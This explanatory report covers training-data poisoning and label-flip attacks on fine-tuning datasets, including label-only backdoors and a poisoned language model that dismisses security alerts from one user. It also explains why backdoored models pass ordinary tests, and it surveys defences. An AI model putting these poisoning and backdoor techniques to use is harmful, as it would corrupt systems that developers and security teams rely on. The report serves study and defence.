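# Training-data poisoning and label-flip attacks on fine-tuning datasets, and dataset isolation as a defence

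## How examples and labels shape a fine-tuned model

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model in which the attacker adds, removes or alters training data to change how the model behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later. The security organisation MITRE lists the poisoning of training data in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This report covers the poisoning of data used for fine-tuning, which is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task or a manner of behaving. One proposed defence is dataset isolation, which means keeping training data where production systems and accounts can reach it only through a controlled transfer.

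A model turns an input into an output using a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then fine-tune it. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "fine-tuning" for any update to the parameters after pretraining, whether it changes all of them or only a small added set. Their definition includes the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

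Fine-tuning datasets range from tens of examples to millions. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, gives 10 examples as the minimum and describes improvements with 50 to 100. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) draws on a public collection of 2,152,112 instruction examples and about 260,000 preference examples.

### Examples and labels

A training example consists of an input and a label, the answer attached to that input. Three kinds of example matter for what follows.

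A classified item pairs an input with a class: an email with "spam" or "not spam", a security alert with "malicious" or "harmless".

In an instruction-response pair, the input is a request and the label is the whole response the model should learn to give. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the manual for a widely used training library, gives a minimal example, with the prompt "The sky is" and the completion "blue".

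A preference pair holds two responses to one prompt, with a label showing which is better. In the same manual, "blue" is in the "chosen" field and "green" is in the "rejected" field. Developers either fine-tune the model on such pairs directly or use them to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses.

A label flip changes an example's label but not its input. For two classes coded 0 and 1, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write the flip as replacing *y* with 1 − *y* in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*; with more classes, the attacker picks one of the wrong labels. With a preference pair, the attacker swaps the contents of the two fields. An instruction-response pair has no single opposite response, so the attacker writes a different one, such as compliance in place of a refusal.

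In clean-label poisoning, the attacker chooses or alters the inputs, but every label is correct for its input, so checking the labels won't reveal the attack. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared threat-intelligence platform but antivirus tools assign its label. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that can also set the label.

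### The force of a wrong label

For example, a classifier might sort security alerts into "malicious" and "harmless". For each alert, it computes a number called a logit and converts it into a probability *p* that the alert is malicious. Training then compares this prediction with the label using a loss, which is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the labelled class. A small loss means the prediction and label agree.

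If an alert is a real attack and the model gives "malicious" a probability of 0.9, the loss with the correct label is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. If someone flips the label to "harmless", which the model gave a probability of only 0.1, the loss becomes −ln 0.1, or 2.303, about 22 times as large.

Training updates the parameters using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the logit rises. For this loss, the gradient is *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 if the label is "malicious" and 0 if it is "harmless". The correct label gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the flipped label gives 0.9 − 0 = +0.9. Training steps go against the gradient, so the correct label pushes the logit up slightly, while the flipped one pushes it down nine times as hard.

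| Probability given to the true class | Loss, correct label | Loss, flipped label | Gradient, correct label | Gradient, flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | −0.10 | +0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.605 | −0.01 | +0.99 |

The imbalance between wrong and right labels grows with the model's confidence in the right answer. When the model gives that answer a probability of 0.99, a wrong label produces a gradient 99 times as large as the right label does, because the right label leaves almost no error to correct.

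However, correctly labelled alerts can offset a flipped one. At a probability of 0.9, nine correctly labelled alerts of the same sort produce a combined gradient of −0.9, which exactly cancels the gradient from the flipped alert. If a share *f* of otherwise identical alerts has flipped labels, the gradients balance at *p* = 1 − *f*. With a tenth of the labels flipped, the model settles at 0.9 and still gives the right answer. The answer changes only when more than half the labels are flipped. This is a simplified case, but it is consistent with NIST's remark that an attacker who wants to degrade a whole model by flipping labels may need to flip a large percentage of the data.

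The balance breaks down if the flipped examples share a feature that the correct examples lack. In the simplest classifiers, the logit is a weighted sum of features, and the gradient on each weight is (*p* − *y*) multiplied by the value of its feature. When a feature is absent, its value is zero, so the gradient is also zero. A million clean examples without the feature therefore have no effect on its weight, and a handful of poisoned examples can determine it. Deep networks share parameters among many features, so the separation is only approximate, but it is the basic reason an attacker can add a behaviour tied to a rare phrase and leave everything else nearly intact.

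Fine-tuning does not check whether labels are true. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which deep networks trained on completely random labels reached zero training error, though they failed on new data. Standard techniques against overfitting did not prevent the networks from fitting the random labels.

The same arithmetic applies to text. A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training loss is the sum of −ln *p* over the tokens of the target response. Training on an altered response therefore shifts the model at every token where that response differs from what the model would have written. For a preference pair, *p* is the probability that the "chosen" response is better, and swapping the two responses changes *p* to 1 − *p*.

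### What attackers want and how researchers measure it

An attacker who can alter training data may have one of three aims.

General degradation makes the model worse at everything, or bad enough that its owner stops using it. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers filled spam messages with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail.

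A targeted error is one the model makes on a few inputs, or on one group of inputs, that the attacker chose in advance. According to NIST, anyone who controls the labels can easily cause such an error by inserting several examples with the label they want the model to learn.

A backdoor is an implanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. It requires more of the attacker than the other two aims, because someone must later include the trigger in an input to the finished model. This is easy with a public chatbot, since any user can type the trigger.

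Backdoor experiments measure attack success rate and accuracy on clean inputs. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted; for a backdoor, those inputs contain the trigger. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example with small open models. The fine-tuning data taught the models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. Khilar added a short phrase to the start of a fraction of the examples and changed their target responses to agree with the user. The resulting models followed the wrong suggestion on nearly all prompts with the phrase, an attack success rate close to 1.00. Without the phrase, they answered about 88% of questions correctly, the same as they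 would have without poisoning.

Both numbers are harder to measure for open-ended responses, because someone has to decide what counts as success. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the model turns rude or aggressive, or refuses without a valid reason, and uses another language model to make that yes-or-no judgement. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also measure how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. This third measurement shows how precisely the model has learned the trigger.

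An attack success rate also needs a comparison with an unpoisoned model, which may sometimes produce the unwanted behaviour by accident. When the attacker wants to degrade the model's general performance, the fall in clean accuracy is also the measure of the attack's success.

### Why a backdoored model can pass its tests

NIST points out that general degradation usually shows up in ordinary performance figures. A backdoor may not, because a test set without the trigger measures only clean accuracy. Khilar's poisoned models would still score their usual 88% on such a test.

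Testers are unlikely to guess the trigger. The model in most of Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 2.4 billion two-token sequences and roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences.

Running more tests on ordinary prompts does not help detect a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested poisoned models of up to 4 billion parameters after each of several later training stages. Each time, the rate of malicious output on clean prompts was 0.0%, and the models were as capable as unpoisoned ones. These models were poisoned during pretraining, but testers of a fine-tuned model face the same problem.

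Developers can also end up testing a model on poisoned data. OpenAI's guide recommends setting aside part of the training dataset for testing before the job runs. If the attacker altered the dataset before the split, the test portion also contains poisoned examples with the attacker's labels. For example, if 100 of 10,000 examples are poisoned and a random tenth is held back, about ten of the 1,000 test examples will be poisoned. A backdoored model is marked correct on those ten when it responds to the trigger as the attacker intended, while a model without the backdoor would lose up to one percentage point of accuracy.

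### The life of a dataset, and who can write to it

Who is in a position to do any of this depends on the stage the dataset has reached.

OpenAI's guide suggests collecting examples from historical data, expert data, logged data and the captured outputs of a larger model. Different people can write to each source. Customers add to the logs whenever they use the product, without having an account on the developer's internal systems. Li and colleagues note that organisations typically gather instruction data from crowd workers or open-source communities, whose contributions are hard to vet. When a larger model supplies the responses, anyone who can influence that model can also indirectly write to the dataset.

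Employees, contractors, crowd workers, users who rate responses and automated tools can all set labels. A labeller can flip a label without changing the input. Souly and colleagues say attackers might infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that the feasibility of such an attack is less well studied than that of planting text on the public web.

Once the data is in a database or a cloud folder, any engineer, administrator or automated service with write permission can change it, and so can an intruder who has stolen one of their credentials. *AI Data Security* (2025), issued by the US National Security Agency with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, tells organisations to guard data against insiders and malicious network activity from the moment they take it in.

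**Preparation.** Scripts then filter, reformat, merge and split the examples. Anyone who can edit a script, or a software library it depends on, can change the data in bulk. Checks at this stage are often for format. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, the researchers discarded 207,771 of the 2,152,112 instruction examples because messages were missing or malformed, and did not further filter the preference pairs except to set some aside for validation. A wrong answer in a valid format passes such a check. Reading every example is impractical, because the full instruction set would take one person about 18 working years at one minute per example.

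**Training job.** Finally someone starts the training and specifies which data file and which base model to use. A person who can alter that specification can substitute a whole dataset without editing a single row. On OpenAI's service the job refers to the uploaded file by an identifier, and the base model may itself be the product of earlier fine-tuning. (OpenAI is closing the service. Organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, and existing customers can start jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.)

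These stages often form a loop, because logs and user feedback from a deployed model go into the next round of fine-tuning. The NSA guidance recommends that organisations protect that material to the same standard as other training data.

Some attacks do not involve the dataset. Li and colleagues list editing a model's parameters directly and publishing a tampered add-on that others download and merge into their own models. In the research they survey, though, the most common assumption is that the attacker manipulates the training data.

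### Write access and read access

An attacker needs write access to poison a dataset, meaning the ability to add, remove or alter examples. Stealing a dataset by copying it requires only read access and may expose trade secrets or private records, but it doesn't change the dataset or the model trained on it.

A person can have write access to a training dataset without read access, or the reverse. A chatbot user whose conversations end up in the training logs can add to the dataset without seeing the rest of it. An analyst with a read-only account can leak the whole dataset but can't poison it. When a company is reported to have "exposed" its training data, whether outsiders could have poisoned it therefore depends on what the exposed account or credential allowed.

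Protecting a dataset from being read is different from protecting it from being changed. Encrypting a stored dataset prevents someone who steals the disk from reading it, but does not stop someone using an account with permission to save changes. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, lets the owner detect changes made since the code was recorded, but does not prevent copying. Reading the data can still help a poisoner. NIST notes that knowledge of the training data and the model can make stronger attacks possible, because the attacker can tailor the poisoned examples to them.

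## Flipped labels in classifiers and in a security-alert model

Suppose a classifier gives every item a score and assigns it to the class whose average score is nearer. Its training set contains four benign items, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four malicious ones, with scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9. The class averages are 2.5 and 7.5, so the boundary between the classes is at 5. The classifier therefore catches a new malicious item with a score of 6.

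An attacker who can flip two labels might change 8 and 9 to "benign". That raises the benign average to 4.5 and lowers the malicious average to 6.5. The boundary moves to 5.5, and the classifier still catches the new item. If the attacker flips 6 and 7 instead, the averages become 3.83 and 8.5, and the boundary moves to 6.17, so the new item passes as benign.

Both attacks flip two labels, but flipping 8 and 9 lowers the malicious average and raises the other, while flipping 6 and 7 raises both. Flipping two malicious items whose scores add up to *s* puts the boundary at (100 − 2*s*)/12. Of the six possible pairs, only 6 and 7 moves it above 6.

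### Finding the best labels to flip

To choose effective flips, an attacker has to predict how the developer's model will turn out after training on the altered labels. Researchers write this as a two-level optimisation, in which the attacker's problem contains the developer's. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) formulates this problem with labels of −1 and +1. *z*ᵢ is 1 if the attacker flips label *i* and 0 otherwise, so the altered label is *y*′ᵢ = *y*ᵢ(1 − 2*z*ᵢ).

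- The attacker chooses *z* to maximise Σ *V*(*y*, *f*′(*x*)) over the test examples, subject to Σ *c*ᵢ*z*ᵢ ≤ *C*.
- The developer chooses *f*′ as the model *f* that minimises γ Σ *V*(*y*′ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ)) + ‖*f*‖² over the training examples.

Here *V* is the loss, *c*ᵢ is the cost of flipping label *i*, and *C* is the total budget. The term ‖*f*‖² penalises complicated models, and γ weights the training errors relative to that penalty.

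The attacker can't judge flips one at a time, because each flip changes the model and so the effect of every other flip. Trying every combination is impractical even for small datasets. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to flip 20 labels out of 300, and the researchers gave up on an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation.

Their shortcut, ALFA, looks for a set of labels on which the original model has a high loss but a newly trained model has a low one. It alternates between choosing flips for the current model and retraining the model on the flipped labels. This usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds, which takes about three seconds for 300 examples. ALFA finds a good set of flips, but not necessarily the best.

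### Early experiments on support vector machines

*BadLabel* (2023) traces label-flip attacks back to 2010, when researchers labelled legitimate emails as spam in a filter's training data. Research over the next few years concentrated on support vector machines, then among the most widely used classifiers. A support vector machine places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes, while tolerating some training errors. The boundary can be straight or curved, depending on a setting.

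In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) proposed an attack that tends to flip the labels of examples the clean model classifies reliably, and coordinates the flips in the two classes to rotate the decision boundary. They also proposed a correction to make the classifier more tolerant of wrong labels.

The 2012 study compared ALFA with three simpler strategies: flipping labels at random, starting with the examples nearest the boundary, and starting with those furthest from it. In a two-dimensional example with 100 training points and a curved boundary, 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised the error rate from 5.1% to 40.8%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it.

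The researchers then used ten real datasets, with equal numbers of test examples from each class, so an error rate of 50% was no better than guessing. For three of these datasets, the table shows the percentage of 200 training labels that an attacker had to flip to reach a 50% error rate.

| Dataset and boundary | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype, curved | 6.6 | 55.8 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
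| a9a, curved | 31.5 | 74.9 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| satimage, curved | 41.8 | 68.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| covtype, straight | 37.0 | 74.4 | 24.6 | 22.6 |
| a9a, straight | 43.7 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 29.8 |
| satimage, straight | 45.4 | 70.3 | 29.8 | 25.5 |

The 2.2% for covtype is only about four labels, but that classifier was already weak, with an error rate above a third before any flips. The curved boundary was easier to corrupt on all three datasets, but the percentage of flipped labels it required grew with the size of the training set, reaching 3.9% on covtype with 300 examples. These small experiments therefore probably understate the percentage an attacker would need to flip in a large dataset.

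Flipping the nearest examples first was the worst strategy here, although it was the best in the nearest-average example at the start. A support vector machine tolerates errors near its boundary, so wrong labels there have little effect. An attacker therefore has to know or guess how the developer's model learns.

In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022) tested ALFA and an improved version of the 2011 attack on five datasets with 500 training examples each. With 20% of the labels flipped, both attacks raised the error rate to almost 50%. When the flips were chosen at random or by distance from the boundary, the error rate hardly reached 30%. These are worst-case figures, since the attacker knew the learning algorithm and the whole training set.

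Random errors are a poor substitute for deliberate ones when testing a defence. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert also attacked the noise-tolerant classifier from the 2011 paper. It withstood random flips, but ALFA still damaged it badly.

### Tabular data and other classifiers

Small neural networks show the same gap between random and chosen flips. In *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) flipped 10% of the labels in ten tabular datasets, such as medical measurements and banknote features. Random flips lowered the networks' test accuracy by an average of 0.98 percentage points. ALFA lowered it by about 7.4 points, and a faster attack they designed for neural networks lowered it by about 7.6.

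Chosen flips can also make a dataset look easier than it is. With random flips, accuracy fell on both the training data and clean test data, so a developer would notice that the model fit the labels poorly. With chosen flips, training accuracy held up, and on the hardest dataset it rose, because the attacks select wrong labels that a model can fit well. Wrong labels are also hard to spot in tabular data, since few people can tell from a row of measurements that its label is wrong.

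The damage from a given share of flipped labels depends heavily on the model. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, by 7.05 percentage points. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost no more than 0.75 points.

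The damage doesn't always grow steadily with the number of flipped labels, either. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports on a quantum classifier trained to recognise network attacks. Flipping 56 or 113 (10%) of its 1,134 attack labels had no measurable effect, and the model still caught every attack in the test set. Flipping 170 made it miss 38.7% of them. A team that tested only up to 10% would have concluded that the classifier was safe. The corrupted model also raised fewer false alarms, which its operators might well have taken for an improvement.

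### A backdoor made only of labels

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can backdoor an image classifier by flipping training labels alone, without altering the images. In a conventional backdoor attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels. A developer who collects the images personally but pays outsiders to label them can therefore still be vulnerable to backdoors.

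In the FLIP attack, the attacker privately trains a model on images containing the trigger and records how each training step changes its parameters. The attacker then uses optimisation to search for labels for the clean images that would change the parameters in nearly the same way. The optimisation minimises the squared distance between the two sets of updated parameters, divided by the squared size of the original step. This gives each image a probability for every class. The attacker then flips the labels of only those images on which a wrong class most clearly outscores the right one.

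The developer never receives the private model or any image with the trigger. But training on the clean images with the altered labels takes the developer's model along a similar path, and it ends up with a similar backdoor.

Deep networks share parameters among many features, so flipped labels on ordinary images can change how a network responds to a trigger pattern that none of those images contains. Visual resemblance to the trigger doesn't explain the effect. When Jha and colleagues chose the images whose pixels best matched the trigger, they needed about ten times as many flips, and the model's accuracy on clean images fell far more.

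The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The attacker wanted the model to classify trucks with the trigger as another class. The table shows the attack success rate for three triggers, and clean accuracy for the wave pattern. All figures except the number of flips are percentages.

| Flipped labels | Faint wave pattern | Patches in the corners | Three altered pixels | Clean accuracy (wave) |
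|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.4 |
| 150 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 3.3 | 92.3 |
| 300 | 54.9 | 95.3 | 6.0 | 92.1 |
| 500 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 10.8 | 91.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 21.2 | 90.7 |
| 1,500 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 29.9 | 89.9 |

With the corner patches, flipping 300 labels, or 0.6% of the total, was enough for the attack to succeed 95.3% of the time. The three-pixel trigger mostly failed, so an attacker who can only change labels can't use just any trigger. Success also depends on the network. With the wave pattern and 1,000 flips, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time on the network in the table but only 48.0% of the time on VGG-19, an older design.

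These figures assume that the attacker knows the training images and the type of network. The attack was weaker when the attacker knew only some of the images. It depended less on knowing the network. With 1,500 flips, labels designed for one network gave a success rate of 98% on a related one. The test closest to fine-tuning used labels designed for a small network to train the last layer of a large pretrained one, and 1,500 flips gave a success rate of 40%.

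Labels can also come from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and some researchers had regarded this as a way to remove backdoors. It worked against a conventionally poisoned teacher: the backdoor attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the teacher but only 0.2% on the student. But when the attacker used a version of FLIP to design the probabilities that the teacher supplied, the student acquired the backdoor, so a developer who uses someone else's teacher can't rule out a backdoor by keeping the images clean.

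### A language model that sorts security alerts

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) examines fine-tuned language models rather than small classifiers. It describes a hypothetical security team at a critical-infrastructure operator that receives far more alerts than it can read, about 90% of which need no investigation. The team uses a language model to discard the harmless alerts and pass on the rest for investigation. It then switches to a fine-tuned version that scores better on a benchmark, but someone has poisoned that version to dismiss every alert from one user.

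The experiment used two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion. The researchers wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious processes, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each alert had a user's name, a line of text and a label. They also wrote 200 malicious alerts from the target user, all labelled "benign". They kept 100 of these for testing and added the other 100 to the main dataset, so about 9% of its 1,100 alerts were poisoned.

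The researchers added new alerts with wrong labels and left the original 1,000 unchanged, so this isn't a pure label flip. An attacker would need either permission to add records or a way to trigger real alerts and control the verdicts on them.

During fine-tuning, the researchers restricted each model's output to two tokens, one for benign and one for malicious, and calculated the loss only on that answer. This in effect made the language models two-class classifiers. The researchers then compared three versions of each model.

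| Model | Version | Accuracy on the validation set | Target user's malicious alerts called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 | Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | Not fine-tuned | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | Fine-tuned on clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

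Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from the target user, so an intruder who took over that user's account could work without the investigator passing on any alerts. A poisoned model would still look like a successful upgrade to someone comparing it with the version without fine-tuning, because accuracy rose from about 18% to 82.7%.

Karlsen and Eilertsen describe the result as a perfect, reliable backdoor, but their figures could also come from models that give every alert the same label. The two poisoned models have the same accuracy, and 82.7% and 17.3% add up to 100%. The test set, a tenth of the poisoned dataset, is 110 alerts. If 19 of them were malicious, a model that called everything malicious would score 17.3%, and one that called everything benign would score 82.7%. Calling everything malicious would also explain the 0% in the last column, and calling everything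 benign would explain the 100%.

If that is what happened, the poisoned models had stopped detecting attacks from all users, not just the target user. The miss rate for other users' malicious alerts would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give it. The clean version of Qwen3 also missed 71% of the target user's attacks, so poisoning accounts for at most 29 percentage points of that model's failure.

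The experiment shows that overall accuracy reveals little when most alerts are harmless. On the original 1,000 alerts, a program that always answered "benign" would be right 85% of the time. Testers would learn more from separate error rates for malicious and benign alerts, and from a comparison with a model fine-tuned on data they trust. That comparison would have shown a 13-point loss of accuracy for Llama but only about three points for Qwen3, which is easier to overlook. The researchers acknowledge that their alerts were simple and uniform, and that real security logs are much messier.

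*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) gives a limit on how much an attack that affects only one class can reduce overall accuracy. If that class makes up a share β of the data, accuracy can't fall by more than β, whatever the model or method. The experiment used a vehicle classifier, with trucks making up about 3% of the examples. After 48 truck labels (0.5% of all labels) were changed to "car", the model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

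Those 48 labels are a small part of the dataset but about a sixth of the trucks. The effect is surprisingly large, because five trucks in six still had the right label and one would expect little change from the simple balance of gradients. The bound doesn't depend on that result. If one user's malicious alerts make up one in a thousand of the test set, a model can miss all of them and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

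### How verdicts become training labels

Security teams produce labels as a by-product of their work. An analyst opens an alert, decides whether it is an attack or a false alarm, and closes the ticket. Each closed ticket contains an input and a label, so a team with thousands of tickets already has a dataset for the next round of fine-tuning.

Other security tools already learn from labels that users supply. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues give the example of collaborative spam filters, where anyone with an email account behind the filter can label messages. They also mention PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, which asks users to confirm its decisions on files they submit and can use the answers to update the classifier. An attacker can submit false labels to either system without breaking into the place where its training data is stored.

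An intruder who has stolen an analyst's account could close the security alerts about their own activity as false alarms. A tired analyst might accept whatever the model suggests. Analysts may never look at alerts the model has dismissed, and if the team's export script counts every closed alert as benign, the model's own mistakes become labels. A model that missed one user's attacks would then be trained on new examples that reinforce the error. Karlsen and Eilertsen didn't test retraining on verdicts, so how fast such an error would grow is unknown.

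An attacker could also poison the model with correctly labelled examples, which is known as clean-label poisoning. The attacker would repeatedly set off harmless activity that resembles a planned attack. The analysts would investigate and correctly close each alert as benign, and the next model would learn to dismiss alerts of that kind.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that receive labelled rows as part of the input each time they make a prediction. The researchers relabel some malicious rows as benign and leave the other values unchanged. The table of past verdicts acts as the training data for these models, so a flipped label takes effect from the next query onwards, without retraining.

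### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Reviewers will have trouble spotting a deliberately wrong verdict on a borderline alert because it looks like an honest mistake. Flipped labels far from the decision boundary are easier to notice. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) expected aggressive attackers to prefer these more noticeable flips, and built a defence on that assumption.

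For each training example, the defence finds the *k* most similar examples. If the share of these neighbours with the most common label is at least a threshold η, the defence gives the example that label. A malicious file mislabelled "benign" will usually have other malicious files as neighbours, and so gets its correct label back.

To test the defence, the researchers wrote an attack that flips labels one at a time, each time choosing the flip that most increases the error on a separate set of examples. They applied it to breast-cancer records, images of the digits 1 and 7, and spam emails, with 100 training examples each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate of a linear classifier rose to 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 times its original level. After relabelling, the error rate was close to its original level for the cancer and spam data and slightly higher for the digits.

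The defence slightly harms the classifier when there is no attack, because it also relabels some genuine examples where the classes overlap. A stricter threshold reduces that harm but lets more of the flipped labels through. Choosing *k* also requires some data that the attacker couldn't tamper with. In these experiments the defenders had 100 trusted examples, as many as in the training set, which is a higher proportion than most developers could obtain.

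A more basic weakness is that the neighbours may be poisoned too. The nearest-average example from the start shows this, with *k* = 3 and η = 0.5. If the attacker flips only the item with a score of 9, its neighbours are 6, 7 and 8, all malicious, and one pass of the defence restores its label. If the attacker flips both 8 and 9, two of the three nearest neighbours of 6 are labelled "benign", and so are two of the three nearest neighbours of 7. The defence then restores 8 and 9 but relabels 6 and 7 as benign. This turns the harmless attack into the harmful one, in which 6 and 7 are flipped, and moves the boundary from 5.5 to 6.17.

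This case is extreme because the attacker has flipped half of the malicious labels. However, Paudice and colleagues themselves say that flipped examples coordinated towards one goal would require more advanced techniques. *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) presents a label-flip attack on nearest-neighbour classification, with a mathematical guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible attack. An attacker who knows a dataset will go through a nearest-neighbour check could plan for it.

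The result also depends on how the defender measures similarity. In the security-alert dataset, a measure based mainly on the alert's text would group the poisoned alerts with correctly labelled attacks from other users, and relabelling could correct their labels. If the measure gives more weight to the user's name, the poisoned alerts will be nearest to one another, so relabelling may not correct them.

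### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier with a guarantee that each prediction would have been the same even if an attacker had flipped up to *r* training labels. The guarantee holds for any choice of flips, including flips aimed at that one prediction. Unlike relabelling, this defence doesn't involve finding the wrong labels.

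In principle, the method works like this. The defender takes the training set and flips each label at random with a small probability *q*, trains a classifier on the result and records its prediction for the new input. Repeating this many times gives a vote. If the winning class has a share *p* of the vote, the prediction is safe for any number of flips *r* that satisfies

*r* ≤ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)) / [2(1 − 2*q*) ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))].

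Random flips turn the original training set, and a version that an attacker has changed in a few places, into much the same collection of altered training sets. The votes of the classifiers trained on them therefore can't differ by much, so a large enough majority stays a majority.

For example, if *q* is 0.3 and the winning class has 99% of the vote, the formula guarantees the prediction against 4 flips. With 90% of the vote it guarantees it against only 1. If *q* is 0.1, even 99% of the vote isn't enough to cover a single flip. More random noise therefore strengthens the guarantee for a given majority, but it also makes the classifiers worse and the majorities smaller. (A tighter calculation covers about twice as many flips, at the price of a longer computation.)

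Training thousands of classifiers for each prediction would be impractical. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using a linear classifier whose prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them calculate a lower bound on the winning share without random sampling. The classifier works on features from a network trained on other data or without labels, so the poisoned labels can't corrupt the features.

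The experiments measured certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose predictions are guaranteed not to change under a given number of label flips. On a training set of 1,800 images of dogs and fish, the researchers could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions with at most 23 label flips per prediction. The smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips.

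The defence tolerated fewer flipped labels on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and fell to chance after 427, a little under 1% of the labels. The defence also reduced ordinary accuracy, from 99.1% to 94.5% when distinguishing the digits 1 and 7.

On the same dataset, the label-only backdoor FLIP reached a success rate of 95.3% with 300 flips when the trigger was a set of corner patches. That is more than the 175 flips at which the smoothed classifier's guarantee still covered half of its predictions. The comparison is loose because the models are different, but the guarantee cannot usefully cover an attacker who controls 1% or 2% of the labels.

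The formula doesn't apply to the security-alert attack. It compares two training sets with the same inputs and different labels, but Karlsen and Eilertsen added 100 new alerts. The calculation also doesn't work for a model whose internal features change during training, so the linear classifier would have to replace the fine-tuned language model.

Later work has extended the guarantees to neural networks. A certificate like the one from smoothing may understate how many flips a prediction can withstand. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) calculates the true worst case for networks with sufficiently wide layers, both for single predictions and a whole test set at once. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to groups of networks that vote, using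 information about each network's internals.

All these guarantees assume a short list of possible labels. A preference between two responses fits that description, but a written response doesn't.

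## How many poisoned examples it takes to implant a behaviour

For models that write free text, researchers have mostly measured attacks rather than proved limits on them. They fine-tune a model on a dataset with a known number of poisoned examples and check whether it learns the attacker's behaviour. The results have led to disagreement over what to count.

Suppose that poisoning 250 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples (2.5%) is enough to implant a backdoor in a model. If success depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned, an attacker needs 25,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of a million. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples, 250 are still enough, though they make up only 0.025% of the data.

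Poisoned examples are also harder to find in the larger dataset. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random examples can expect to see 25 poisoned ones in the smaller dataset, but has only a 22% chance of seeing any in the larger one.

### A hundred examples among five thousand

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made early measurements of how many poisoned examples it takes to implant a behaviour in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests and responses from many tasks. Developers often gathered this data from outsiders. Some academic collections were open to contributions from anyone, and OpenAI used prompts its customers submitted. The attacker in this study can insert 50 to 500 examples into a much larger pool but can't see the model's parameters.

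The trigger was an ordinary phrase, such as a famous name, that users might type on their own. The attacker wanted the model to judge any text containing it as positive or harmless, regardless of its other content.

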